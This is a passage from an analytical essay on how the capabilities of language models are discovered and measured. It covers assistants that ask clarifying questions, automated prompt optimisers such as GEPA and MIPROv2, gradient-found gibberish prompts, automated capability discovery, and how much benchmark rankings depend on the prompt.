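The gap between companies grew rapidly between January and June. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10 per cent with the middle 10 per cent. In June the top firms produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user, up from 2.6 times in January. The ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing. The earlier factor of seven compared individual Plus subscribers, so it isn't part of the same series.

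OpenAI ranks the firms by tokens, so the top group will always be far ahead on tokens, and the growth is the informative part. Much of that growth probably reflects the spread of agents, which generate large amounts of text as they carry out long tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex accounted for 64 per cent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT at these customers. A company that moved its programmers to agents would pull far ahead on tokens of one that used only chat, even if the other had little programming to do. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

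In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans treats low use as a problem with the product. Evans notes that 80 per cent of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only about 5 per cent of users pay. In Evans's view, OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks *product-market fit*, a product that clearly meets a demand. A better model may not help someone who can't think of a use for the current one.

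Evans offers two explanations for these people. A chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need, or they may not know what to type. Only the second, the "blank screen problem", is a failure to discover capabilities. Goedecke's late discoveries fit that explanation, as does the advice that using AI well takes practice. Goedecke also argues that new models improve most at what their predecessors already did well, so a sense of models' strengths stays useful even as older prompting tricks become less so. However, this is one engineer's experience, and software is unusually well suited to agents.

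Usage records can't separate the two explanations, because neither a person who doesn't know about the data analysis feature nor a person who has no data will have used it. A company could separate them with an experiment that shows the feature, with an example from each person's own work, to a random half of the people who have never used it. The share who went on using it would indicate how many had been missing something.

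### Suggestions, templates and instruction files

When users don't know what to ask, the simplest remedy is for the system to suggest something. Subramonyam and colleagues found suggestions in many of the 12 systems they reviewed, but they thought the sample tasks on ChatGPT's start page were too general to help people plan their own work. Other systems show several answers side by side. Spellburst, a tool for making computer art, places each version on a canvas and connects it to the versions it came from, so artists can see what each prompt change did. These designs are sensible, but the review only catalogued them and did not measure whether they helped users discover more of what the model could do.

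Suggestions from colleagues may work better, since they come from people who know the job. A relative solved Goedecke's problem with Copilot. OpenAI reports that its heaviest business users hold internal demonstrations and run forums for sharing uses, but it gives no figures for what these achieve.

Templates help with description by reminding people what to include. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a collection of them for everyday tasks and uses language models as judges to rate prompting strategies. These ratings can indicate whether a strategy improves an answer, but not whether a person in a hurry would look up the template or fill it in properly.

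With a reusable instruction file, people don't have to remember the details each time. The secretary, or a more experienced colleague, could write down once that every message must keep its dates and amounts, and the assistant would load that instruction when needed. OpenAI calls such files *skills*. In June, 19 per cent of weekly active users at the top firms used them, compared with 3 per cent at typical firms. These figures measure adoption, and a firm may use more skills because it already uses AI heavily. Researchers separately study software that rewrites users' prompts automatically.

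### Assistants that ask

An assistant could make up for an incomplete description by asking about it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested how often models do this by removing information from 4,930 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, one request was "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". They first removed the goal by replacing "summarize" with "work on", while keeping the five bullet points and the economic focus. In a vaguer version, they also removed those details, leaving only "Help me work on this article".

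The seven models Zhang and colleagues tested almost always answered without asking for the missing information. When only the goal was missing, the models asked a question in 0.8 to 8.8 per cent of cases. For the vaguest requests, they did so in 1.2 to 10.8 per cent, and GPT-5.4 asked most often. Model size made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, which mostly rewards models for answering at once.

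They then tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often, first with a prompt that encouraged questions and then with further training. In training, the model earned a reward for questions that recovered missing information or led to a better final answer. The table gives the share of requests to which it responded with a question:

| Version of the model | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
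|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With the prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the prompt's effect as confirmation that the model already had the ability to ask and that something was suppressing it. The last column suggests a narrower conclusion, that the prompt made the model more likely to ask but no better at telling when a question was needed. With the prompt, the model questioned complete requests about as often as vague ones, and only the trained model clearly separated the two. The same distinction mattered for GPT-3 and the nonsense questions, although GPT-3 did reject nonsense much more often than sensible questions.

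The training also improved the final answers, but not all of the improvement came from asking questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an answer covered what the user wanted, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for requests that left out the goal. It rose about as much for complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the trained model hardly ever asked about those. The gain was clearly larger only for the vaguest requests, where the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A language model simulated the users and supplied a missing detail whenever a question matched it. Zhang and colleagues expect real users, who may answer only in part or change the subject, to benefit less.

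### Assistants that offer options

Questions help only if the user knows the answer. The secretary can say at once that the dates should stay, but someone who wants "a unique tone" for a personal essay may not know which tone until they have read and disliked a few drafts. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models for this situation with simulated users whose wishes start out vague and become more specific during the conversation.

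Each simulated user has a tree of wishes. "An animal" might branch into "a pet", and "a pet" into "a cat". The user can mention only the wishes they have discovered so far, and discovers a more specific one when the model asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it. If Iₜ is the set of discovered wishes at turn t, the model's reward for its reply is

|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − length penalty

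The first part of the score counts newly discovered wishes, and the penalty for a long reply is at most 1. A broad question such as "What type of pet?" earns nothing if the user hasn't yet thought of cats, while three short sketches with different animals may earn a point.

Kim and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model, and tested them on stories, articles and drawings. In story writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B uncovered 45.2 per cent of the wishes that counted towards the score. The untrained version uncovered 35.2 per cent, or 39.0 per cent with a prompt telling it to help users discover what they wanted. A similar prompt made Llama worse, because Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Training did not improve Llama's results on articles.

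The simulation somewhat favours this approach, because Kim and colleagues built simulated users who can't answer broad questions. So they also ran a study with 75 people, who each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Some participants said the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming. Those who used the prompted model complained that it wasted time before starting. Of the people who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the prompted one. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between the trained and original models amounts to one person.

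## Can the search for prompts and tasks be automated?

An assistant that asks questions or shows sketches still relies on a person to respond. Software can search without a person, and it can try far more wordings than a person could. If the task is already known, a program can search for a prompt that gets the model to do it. This works well when there is a way to grade the answers. Other programs search for tasks that nobody has thought of trying. They are cruder because they also need a way to determine what counts as success.

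### From one guess to many

When Honovich and colleagues had InstructGPT name a task from five examples, its answer was often wrong. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned this request into a search. Their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer, has a model propose many instructions for the same examples. It tries each one on a few graded examples, drops those with low scores and tests the rest on more. The aim is to find

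ρ* = arg max over ρ of E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

where ρ is an instruction, Q an input, A the correct answer and f the score on one example, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E stands for the average over all the inputs that the task might include. In Schlangen's terms, the program looks for the description whose prompt-induced function agrees most often with the intended function.

On Honovich's 24 tasks, the selected instructions averaged 0.810 with InstructGPT, compared with 0.749 for instructions that people wrote, counting only the middle half of the results. The selected instructions also beat the single-guess method on every task. InstructGPT could evidently describe most of these tasks well enough, but its first description was often not its best. Having the model write variations on the best instructions improved the scores only slightly.

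### One cycle of a current optimiser

Later optimisers also learn from mistakes. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one that uses the model's failed attempts to rewrite the prompt. In one of their test tasks, a trusted model rewrites a user's request without personal details, an outside model answers it, and the trusted model adapts the answer for the user. The score combines the quality of the answer with how little private information leaked. The researchers used 111 requests for training, 111 for selecting among prompts and 221 for the final test. The starting prompt was little more than a one-line instruction to create a "privacy-preserving request".

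The search then runs as follows:

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on all the selection requests and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training requests. It records the model's reasoning and output, along with the grader's comments.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record and the comments, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three requests and discards it if the average score hasn't improved.
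5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new prompt on all the selection requests and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection requests. The researchers then score that prompt on the test requests, which played no part in the search.

On the privacy task, an early revision included an instruction to leave out names, dates, places and web addresses. A later one added that a request for a character profile should state that the character is fictional. During the search, the score rose from 82.3 to 91.0, then to 94.4 and 94.7. On the test requests, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 78.6 with the starting prompts and 94.5 with the prompts GEPA found.

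Three requests are very few to judge a revision by. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the model gets half of them right, and a revision doesn't change its accuracy. The new prompt will still beat the old one on three requests about 34 per cent of the time, by luck. Step 5 catches most of these false improvements, but it uses most of GEPA's budget.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the best prompts for each selection item and picks among them in proportion to the number of items on which they lead. Suppose one version of the secretary's instruction works on three notes out of four, and another works only on the fourth. GEPA would revise the second version a quarter of the time. A greedy search would keep revising the first, which has the higher average, and lose whatever the second got right. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score from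 48.8 to 61.3, while always revising the current best prompt raised it to 54.9.

### Gains and costs

The main competing optimiser in these tests was MIPROv2. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version for programs that call a language model several times. MIPROv2 runs the program on training inputs and keeps the successful runs as worked examples. A language model then reads a summary of the data and the program and writes candidate instructions. MIPROv2 tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination. It uses the scores to choose among its candidates but not to write new ones.

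Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. These are the average test scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark. Each run consists of putting one item through the whole system and grading the result. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark and did better than GEPA only on competition mathematics, where it scored 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. Running GEPA on all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86.

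The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions about the form of an answer, it rose only from 47.8 to 52.7.

The starting prompt for HotpotQA helps to explain the jump. The system searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds and then has the model write a second search query. The original instruction for this step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It omitted the fact that a first search had taken place and the purpose of the second. GEPA's version includes both, along with an instruction to look for the missing articles instead of rephrasing the question. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the task that the original prompt lacked. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with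 other programs but not with a careful human writer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a person could have achieved with an hour's thought.

An optimiser can also lower a model's score. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from separate lines of revision reduced Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2. IFBench tests models on kinds of constraint that don't occur in the training data, so a prompt adapted to the training constraints could easily be wrong for the new ones.

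### What the search needs

The secretary would first need graded examples to use such a program. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used between 100 and 300 for each search, half to find failures and half to choose among the revised prompts, and kept a separate test set. The smallest set in the GEPA experiments had 90 mathematics problems. A school office has plenty of old notes, but somebody would have to write a good message for each one or judge the model's attempts.

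The choice of examples also limits what the optimiser can learn. If none of the old notes mentions a deadline, no run can fail by leaving one out, so the optimiser gets no evidence that the prompt needs a rule about deadlines. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) address this by generating new examples around each failure, checking them and feeding them back into the search. Across eight benchmarks, their method scored 16.5 points above the unoptimised prompts and beat every other optimiser they tested. The new examples also improved other optimisers' results by 2 to 9 points.

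A program also needs a way to score answers, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for a message that should sound friendly but not too familiar. The optimiser can make answers worse in any way the grader doesn't measure. An average score can also hide that a revision fixes some items and breaks others. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined this problem on a task about hearsay evidence in law, with GPT-4o-mini. When the optimiser received a list of the items that its last edit had fixed or broken, its next edits changed the result on an average of 3.1 examples per round, compared with 5.2 without the list. The experiment had only five runs per condition, but giving the optimiser such a list is sensible. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) includes similar advice in its rules for an optimising agent, which is instructed to sort failures by the type of reasoning error, make small edits and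 check which items have flipped before undoing a change.

Finally, the model has to succeed sometimes. MIPROv2 in its most thorough setting collects 18 successful runs to use as examples. That takes about 47 runs if the model succeeds 38 per cent of the time, and about 18,000 if it succeeds once in a thousand. If the starting prompt never works, MIPROv2 collects no examples. GEPA can learn from failures, because the grader's comments may explain what was wrong. But it keeps a revision only if the score goes up, so if every prompt scores zero, its pool of prompts never grows. Partial credit helps, because a revision can then raise the score even if the model finds only two of three articles. For an evaluator, this is the method's worst weakness, because a search ought to find the capabilities that the usual prompts never bring out.

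Even a successful search needs a separate test, because when many prompts are compared, part of the winner's selection score is due to luck. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept notes on which changes had helped and then chose a prompt it had never scored on the selection items. That prompt got 52.0 per cent of 150 test questions right, compared with 49.3 per cent for the prompt with the best selection score. The difference is four questions, which is too small to show that notes are a better guide than scores.

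### Are the prompts natural?

Schlangen wanted natural descriptions to be enough, without tuning to a model's quirks. GEPA's prompts read naturally in plain English, and a privacy-minded colleague could have written most of the rules about names and dates. But some are several pages long, and few people would write such prompts without first studying dozens of failures.

Trying a prompt on another model is a rough test of how much it depends on the quirks of the model it was optimised for. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts achieved about three quarters of the gain from direct optimisation, as one would expect if they mostly describe the task. Not all optimisers produce prompts that transfer this well.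 *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which machine-optimised prompts often did worse on new models. Optimised prompts can also change which model comes first in a ranking.

Some prompts found by automated search may work because they supply information the model lacked. In GEPA, the model that rewrites prompts is instructed to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task. A rule about which details count as private only explains what the user wants, but a list of facts the model didn't know would be closer to the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out.

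A program that doesn't have to write English can find much stranger prompts. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from ordinary requests such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." They had Vicuna, a small open model, write 100 responses to each one, and then searched for a different string that would make the same responses as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference between the original prompt p* and the new string p by

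d(p*‖p) = E[log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)]

where E is the average over responses to the original. The measure is zero only if the two prompts lead to the same responses with the same probabilities.

The search changes one token at a time. For each position in the string, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements, then tries some of them. The gradients indicate how a small change to the input would affect the result. For the soil request, the search ended with "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4, which had also seen the 100 responses, guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" That sentence is readable, but its distance from the original was 19.4.

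The garbled string was a closer match than GPT-4's guess for about 92 per cent of 100 requests, at least when the search started from that guess. The strings also worked on models not used in the search. In a separate run, GPT-4 judged that 75 of the 100 strings got a faithful answer from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Penalising strings that didn't look like English made the match worse.

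Melamed and colleagues tested which parts of the garbled prompts matter by replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This generally harmed the garbled prompts more than the ordinary ones, so the odd fragments matter as well as the readable ones, such as "aerate soil".

Melamed and colleagues established that many different strings lead to nearly the same function, and that people would never write some of them. They did not show that gibberish is better than English. GPT-4 made only one guess at each prompt, while the program searched at length, and GPT-4's guess about the soil left out the number two. The original prompt, which was readable, also had a distance of exactly zero in every case. The experiment can't reveal a function that only gibberish brings out, because each function was defined by an English sentence.

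Researchers once hoped that such strings could replace handwritten prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls that goal "somewhat obsolete" because models now respond much better to natural language. GEPA's prompts, which are in natural language, are consistent with this view.

### Reachable, but not by a person

The control theory of Bhargava and colleagues gives a way to say what any string at all could achieve. For a text x₀ and a prompt u that comes before it, the reachable set is

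R(k, x₀) = all outputs y for which some u of at most k tokens makes the model produce y

Short prompts could almost always produce next tokens that were already likely. When Bhargava and colleagues chose targets from the full range of tokens, from most to least likely, their program found a prompt that worked for Falcon-7b only 46 per cent of the time. Prompts may also exist for the other 54 per cent, since the program could have missed them. Surprisingly, among the tokens it did reach, the unlikely ones needed prompts about as short as the likely ones.

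Bhargava and colleagues also have a result in the other direction, for a single layer of attention heads. The text x₀ contributes something to the layer's output that points away from the desired output. Each token of the prompt can cancel only a limited amount of it. The target is therefore out of reach if

‖Y⊥‖ > k · γ

where ‖Y⊥‖ is the size of the unwanted contribution, k is the number of tokens in the prompt, and γ is a limit that depends on the layer's weights and on the text. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles what it can cancel. This is a real proof of impossibility, which no amount of failed prompting could provide. But it covers one layer, and a language model stacks dozens of them, so nobody can yet use it to show that a whole model lacks a capability.

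Even when some prompt would produce a given output, a person may be unable to find it because there are too many possible strings. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens. Even if a billion billion of them worked, a random attempt would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. The search program can find one because it uses gradients to work out which changes bring it closer to the output. A chatbot user sees only the answer, and a wrong answer to a garbled prompt doesn't show which part to change.

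People try only meaningful sentences, which are a tiny and well-chosen part of all strings. If a working prompt is among them, people have a fair chance of finding it. If none is, D(S, C, B) is practically zero for a person with a text box but may be close to 1 for a program with access to the weights. The program's success would then be very weak evidence of what users will find, unless someone publishes the string.

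### Letting a model think of the tasks

All these programs start with a task. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a model come up with the tasks as well. A "scientist" model proposes tasks, and a "subject" model attempts them. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both.

The search keeps an archive that begins with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with specific items, instructions and a scoring method. It checks its proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject does. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, with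 a chain of thought. A program checks the answer if there is a single correct one, and GPT-4o judges the rest. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a discovered weakness.

After 5,000 proposals, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including legal interpretation, recipes, poetry and code. Each task cost about ten cents. Around a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end.

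Some of the results differed in ways that would be hard to guess from a benchmark average. GPT-4o solved a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about neighbours and their pets, with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online. But when it had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

Other highlights are debatable. In one reported failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer still contained "Dog". But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program following the instructions literally would have produced the same answer. In a reported success, GPT-4o named a solid from three views. On the plainest reading, the shape is 7 units high in the front view but 5 in the side view, so an ideal answer would have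 questioned the task.

Lu and colleagues checked the grading with a survey. People considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged GPT-4o's answers, and their verdicts compare with the automatic ones as follows:

| | Automatic verdict: correct | Automatic verdict: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People: wrong | 17.0% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of correct answers that the grader accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. They describe the agreement as high, with a slight bias towards leniency, but the table supports a harsher view. The automatic grader accepted 79 per cent of the answers that people marked wrong. A grader that accepted everything would have an F1 of about 0.88, which is slightly higher. People also disagreed with most of the grader's rejections. The people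 in the survey will have made mistakes too, especially on the hardest tasks, where agreement was lowest. Still, the lists of capabilities and weaknesses are best read as suggestions for a person to check.

A weakness on the list may also be due to a missed prompt. The system tries many tasks but gives the subject only the scientist's own instructions for each, and the novelty filter would probably discard a second wording of the same task. A prompt optimiser could search for better prompts for the tasks the subject failed. At GEPA's price of roughly $14 per benchmark, doing this for all 1,330 tasks would cost about $19,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The obstacle is that the optimiser would also favour prompts that produce wrong answers the grader marks as correct.

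### Looking for gaps from the inside

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for untested areas without having a model invent tasks. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, which they call concepts. Each concept tends to respond to one topic or situation, and software labels it, for example as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

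They then run existing benchmarks through the model and record how strongly each item activates each concept. If a concept hardly ever becomes active, the benchmarks have a gap there. To find gaps in the model, they calculate its score for a concept c as

score(c) = Σ m(i) · s(i) ÷ Σ s(i)

where m(i) is the model's result on item i and s(i) is how strongly that item activates the concept. Suppose a concept for deadlines has strengths of 3, 1 and 0 on three items, and the model fails the first and passes the others. Its score for deadlines is 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent, although it passed two thirds of the test.

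Ten benchmarks together left out 314 of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, about 1 per cent. One was "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", a notable omission because the assistants that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely asked about incomplete requests. Another was about regulatory compliance, while English football was among the best-covered subjects.

The results for a single benchmark are easier to check. Although no one had specified what to look for, the method found that compilers and computer security were badly under-represented in SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. The gap is real, since SWE-Bench's items come from twelve software projects, and none of them is a compiler or a security tool.

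The model's supposed weaknesses are harder to interpret. Llama scored worst on concepts such as palindromes, cooking times and politely turning down inappropriate requests. But a concept can be active in an item without making it difficult. If deadlines occur mainly in long, complicated notes, the model may fail because of the length and still get a low score for deadlines. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The scores barely changed when they repeatedly left out a random fifth of the items, but a misleading association can be just as stable as a real one.

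### What a model's own ideas leave out

When Lu and colleagues replaced the scientist with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks instead of 1,330. Claude covered most of the same areas and added odder tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The search also found that GPT-4o used animal names when told to build a cipher from colour names. The subject was the same model in both searches, so the first list had reflected which tasks GPT-4o proposed as well as what it could do.

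Lu and colleagues also found that repeated runs with the same scientist led to similar collections of tasks, and they suggest these collections could serve as a stable signature of a model. But a scientist that overlooks some kind of task would overlook it in every run. Using several different scientists, as they recommend, should help, though it may help less if the models learned from much the same text and tend to overlook the same things.

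Searching by concepts avoids some of this dependence, since the concepts come from the model under test. But it can't detect a gap in something the model doesn't represent at all. It also finds only topics, so if it shows that no benchmark covers regulatory compliance, somebody still has to write the questions. Bohacek and colleagues suggest giving the labels of neglected concepts to a language model and having it write new test items, which would make the search depend on a model's suggestions again.

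Both methods also worked with text and mostly with short exercises. The abilities that evaluators missed on ARC-AGI-3 appeared only over long games, in a setup that preserved the model's reasoning. A search through single questions would have missed them too. Neither method would have suggested Goedecke's early-morning review of overnight messages, which requires an agent with access to the messages and a person who wants them sorted.

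## How far do benchmark results depend on the prompt?

Most published benchmark scores involve no search for a prompt. The organisers write one task description, insert each question into it and give the same text to every model. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford University, usually works this way. Its creators wanted developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations", as quoted in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025). This aim is sensible and close to Schlangen's ideal of natural task descriptions. But the resulting score only measures how a model performs with one prompt, and the model might perform better with another reasonable prompt.

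That wouldn't affect a ranking if a poor prompt cost every model the same number of points. Suppose the score of model m with prompt p is a sum:

score(m, p) = a(m) + b(p) + c(m, p) + noise

Here a(m) is how good the model is in general, b(p) is how much the prompt helps all models equally, and c(m, p) is how well the prompt suits this particular model. The noise comes from the choice of questions and chance in the output. When two models get the same prompt, b(p) cancels out of the difference between their scores. Only c and the noise can put the weaker model ahead, so prompts can have large effects on scores without changing the ranking.

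### Colons, capitals and synonyms

In older models, benchmark results depended very heavily on the prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of prompts for 53 tasks while keeping the meaning of the instructions and worked examples the same. They varied the capitals in labels such as "Answer", the punctuation after the label, and whether answer options had letters or Roman numerals. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. The gaps persisted in larger models and when prompts included more examples.

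A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one model led by at least 2 points with one layout, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14 per cent of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so most of the reversals are unlikely to be noise.

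*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found much the same when rewording the instructions. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model from the same family, by 46. A benchmark's organisers probably couldn't have chosen the fair wording in advance. These models were small by current standards, though, and the results of later studies on stronger models are more mixed.

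### Five prompts for six models

Aali and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical. They compared five prompting methods, starting with HELM's own prompt, which doesn't ask for written reasoning. The second method put the same instruction into a structured template, and the third added a request for a chain of thought. The other two were the optimisers MIPROv2 and BFRS, which is simpler and searches only for good worked examples.

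Averaged over all models and benchmarks, HELM's prompt scored 60.5 per cent, the template 61.4, the chain-of-thought prompt 66.2 and the optimised prompts 66.3. Most of the improvement came from letting the models reason in writing, which adds about 160 tokens to the prompt. The optimised prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's but scored about the same as the chain-of-thought prompt.

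Choosing the best of the five methods for each model gave an average gain of about 6 points over HELM's prompt. The gain was 12.6 points for the small Qwen3 4B and only 2.3 for o3 Mini, the one reasoning model in the group. The small gain makes sense, since o3 Mini reasons whether or not the prompt asks for it. All six models got the same HELM prompt, but it made the other five answer without working through the questions.

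This probably explains the most prominent reversal in the study, on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions called MMLU-Pro:

| Method | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Template | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Template with chain of thought | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| BFRS | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| MIPROv2 | 76.1% | 80.6% |

With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini leads Claude by 0.8 points. With each model's best prompt, o3 Mini rises to 78.4 and Claude to 80.6, so Claude leads by 2.2. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in both cases. With the best prompts, the interval is 75.3 to 81.5 for o3 Mini and 78.2 to 83.0 for Claude. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially as both models answered the same questions, but these figures alone aren't enough to tell which model is better.

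The highest of several scores also tends to be inflated by luck. An interval of ±3.1 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6. If five prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 1.8 points on average. The errors here are not independent, because every prompt was tested on the same questions, so the actual excess should be smaller. Even so, o3 Mini's gain of 1.3 points could easily be luck.

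The results on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, are harder to dismiss. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0 per cent and Claude 21.0, and the intervals are far apart. When Claude was prompted to write out the steps in a chain of thought, it scored 35.3, while o3 Mini's best result was 34.7. A buyer who saw only the scores from HELM's prompt would have wrongly thought o3 Mini much better at medical arithmetic.

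### Counting the pairs that change places

Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but that count treats a swap between two near-equals the same as a complete reshuffle. Kendall's tau, written τ, measures the size of the change. It considers every pair of models and checks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. In the version that Mizrahi and colleagues use, which allows for ties,

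τ = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)]

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, Q is the number in opposite orders, and T and U are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second ranking only. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used τ to compare rankings before and after prompt optimisation. Most of them work at the software company SAP, where engineers normally adapt a prompt to a model before using it in a product. They therefore optimised the instruction separately for each of five models, whose names they withheld. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the scores were:

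| Model | Shared prompt | Own optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| C | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| D | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| E | 81.3% | 88.7% |

Of the ten pairs among the five models, five kept their order (B stayed ahead of A, for example), four reversed, and one, D and E, had started tied. So τ = (5 − 4) ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.11. Over eight datasets, three public and five from SAP's own business, τ ranged from −0.40 to 0.95 and averaged 0.23. Ignoring ties, an average of 0.23 means that about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings.

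With only five models, τ is a very coarse measure, which weakens this evidence that a shared prompt misleads. Swapping two adjacent models lowers τ by 0.2, and two random orderings of five models have a τ of 0.4 or more 24 per cent of the time, so the figure for any one dataset means little. The average over eight datasets is more informative, but Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary.

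The models' scores were also so close that almost any change could reorder them. The GSM8K percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 2 points. With the shared prompt, the best and worst models were only 4.3 points apart. On OpenbookQA, a science quiz, τ was slightly negative, but the optimised scores were all between 94.8 and 97.2 per cent.

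Some of the changes were far too large to be noise. Model B's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6 to 73.1 per cent with an optimised prompt. In the example that Sadjoli and colleagues print, the model returned empty fields with the original prompt, and the optimised prompt corrected this. A company that chose a model by the original scores would have rejected B for a fault that a better prompt could largely fix.

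### Wrong answers and misread answers

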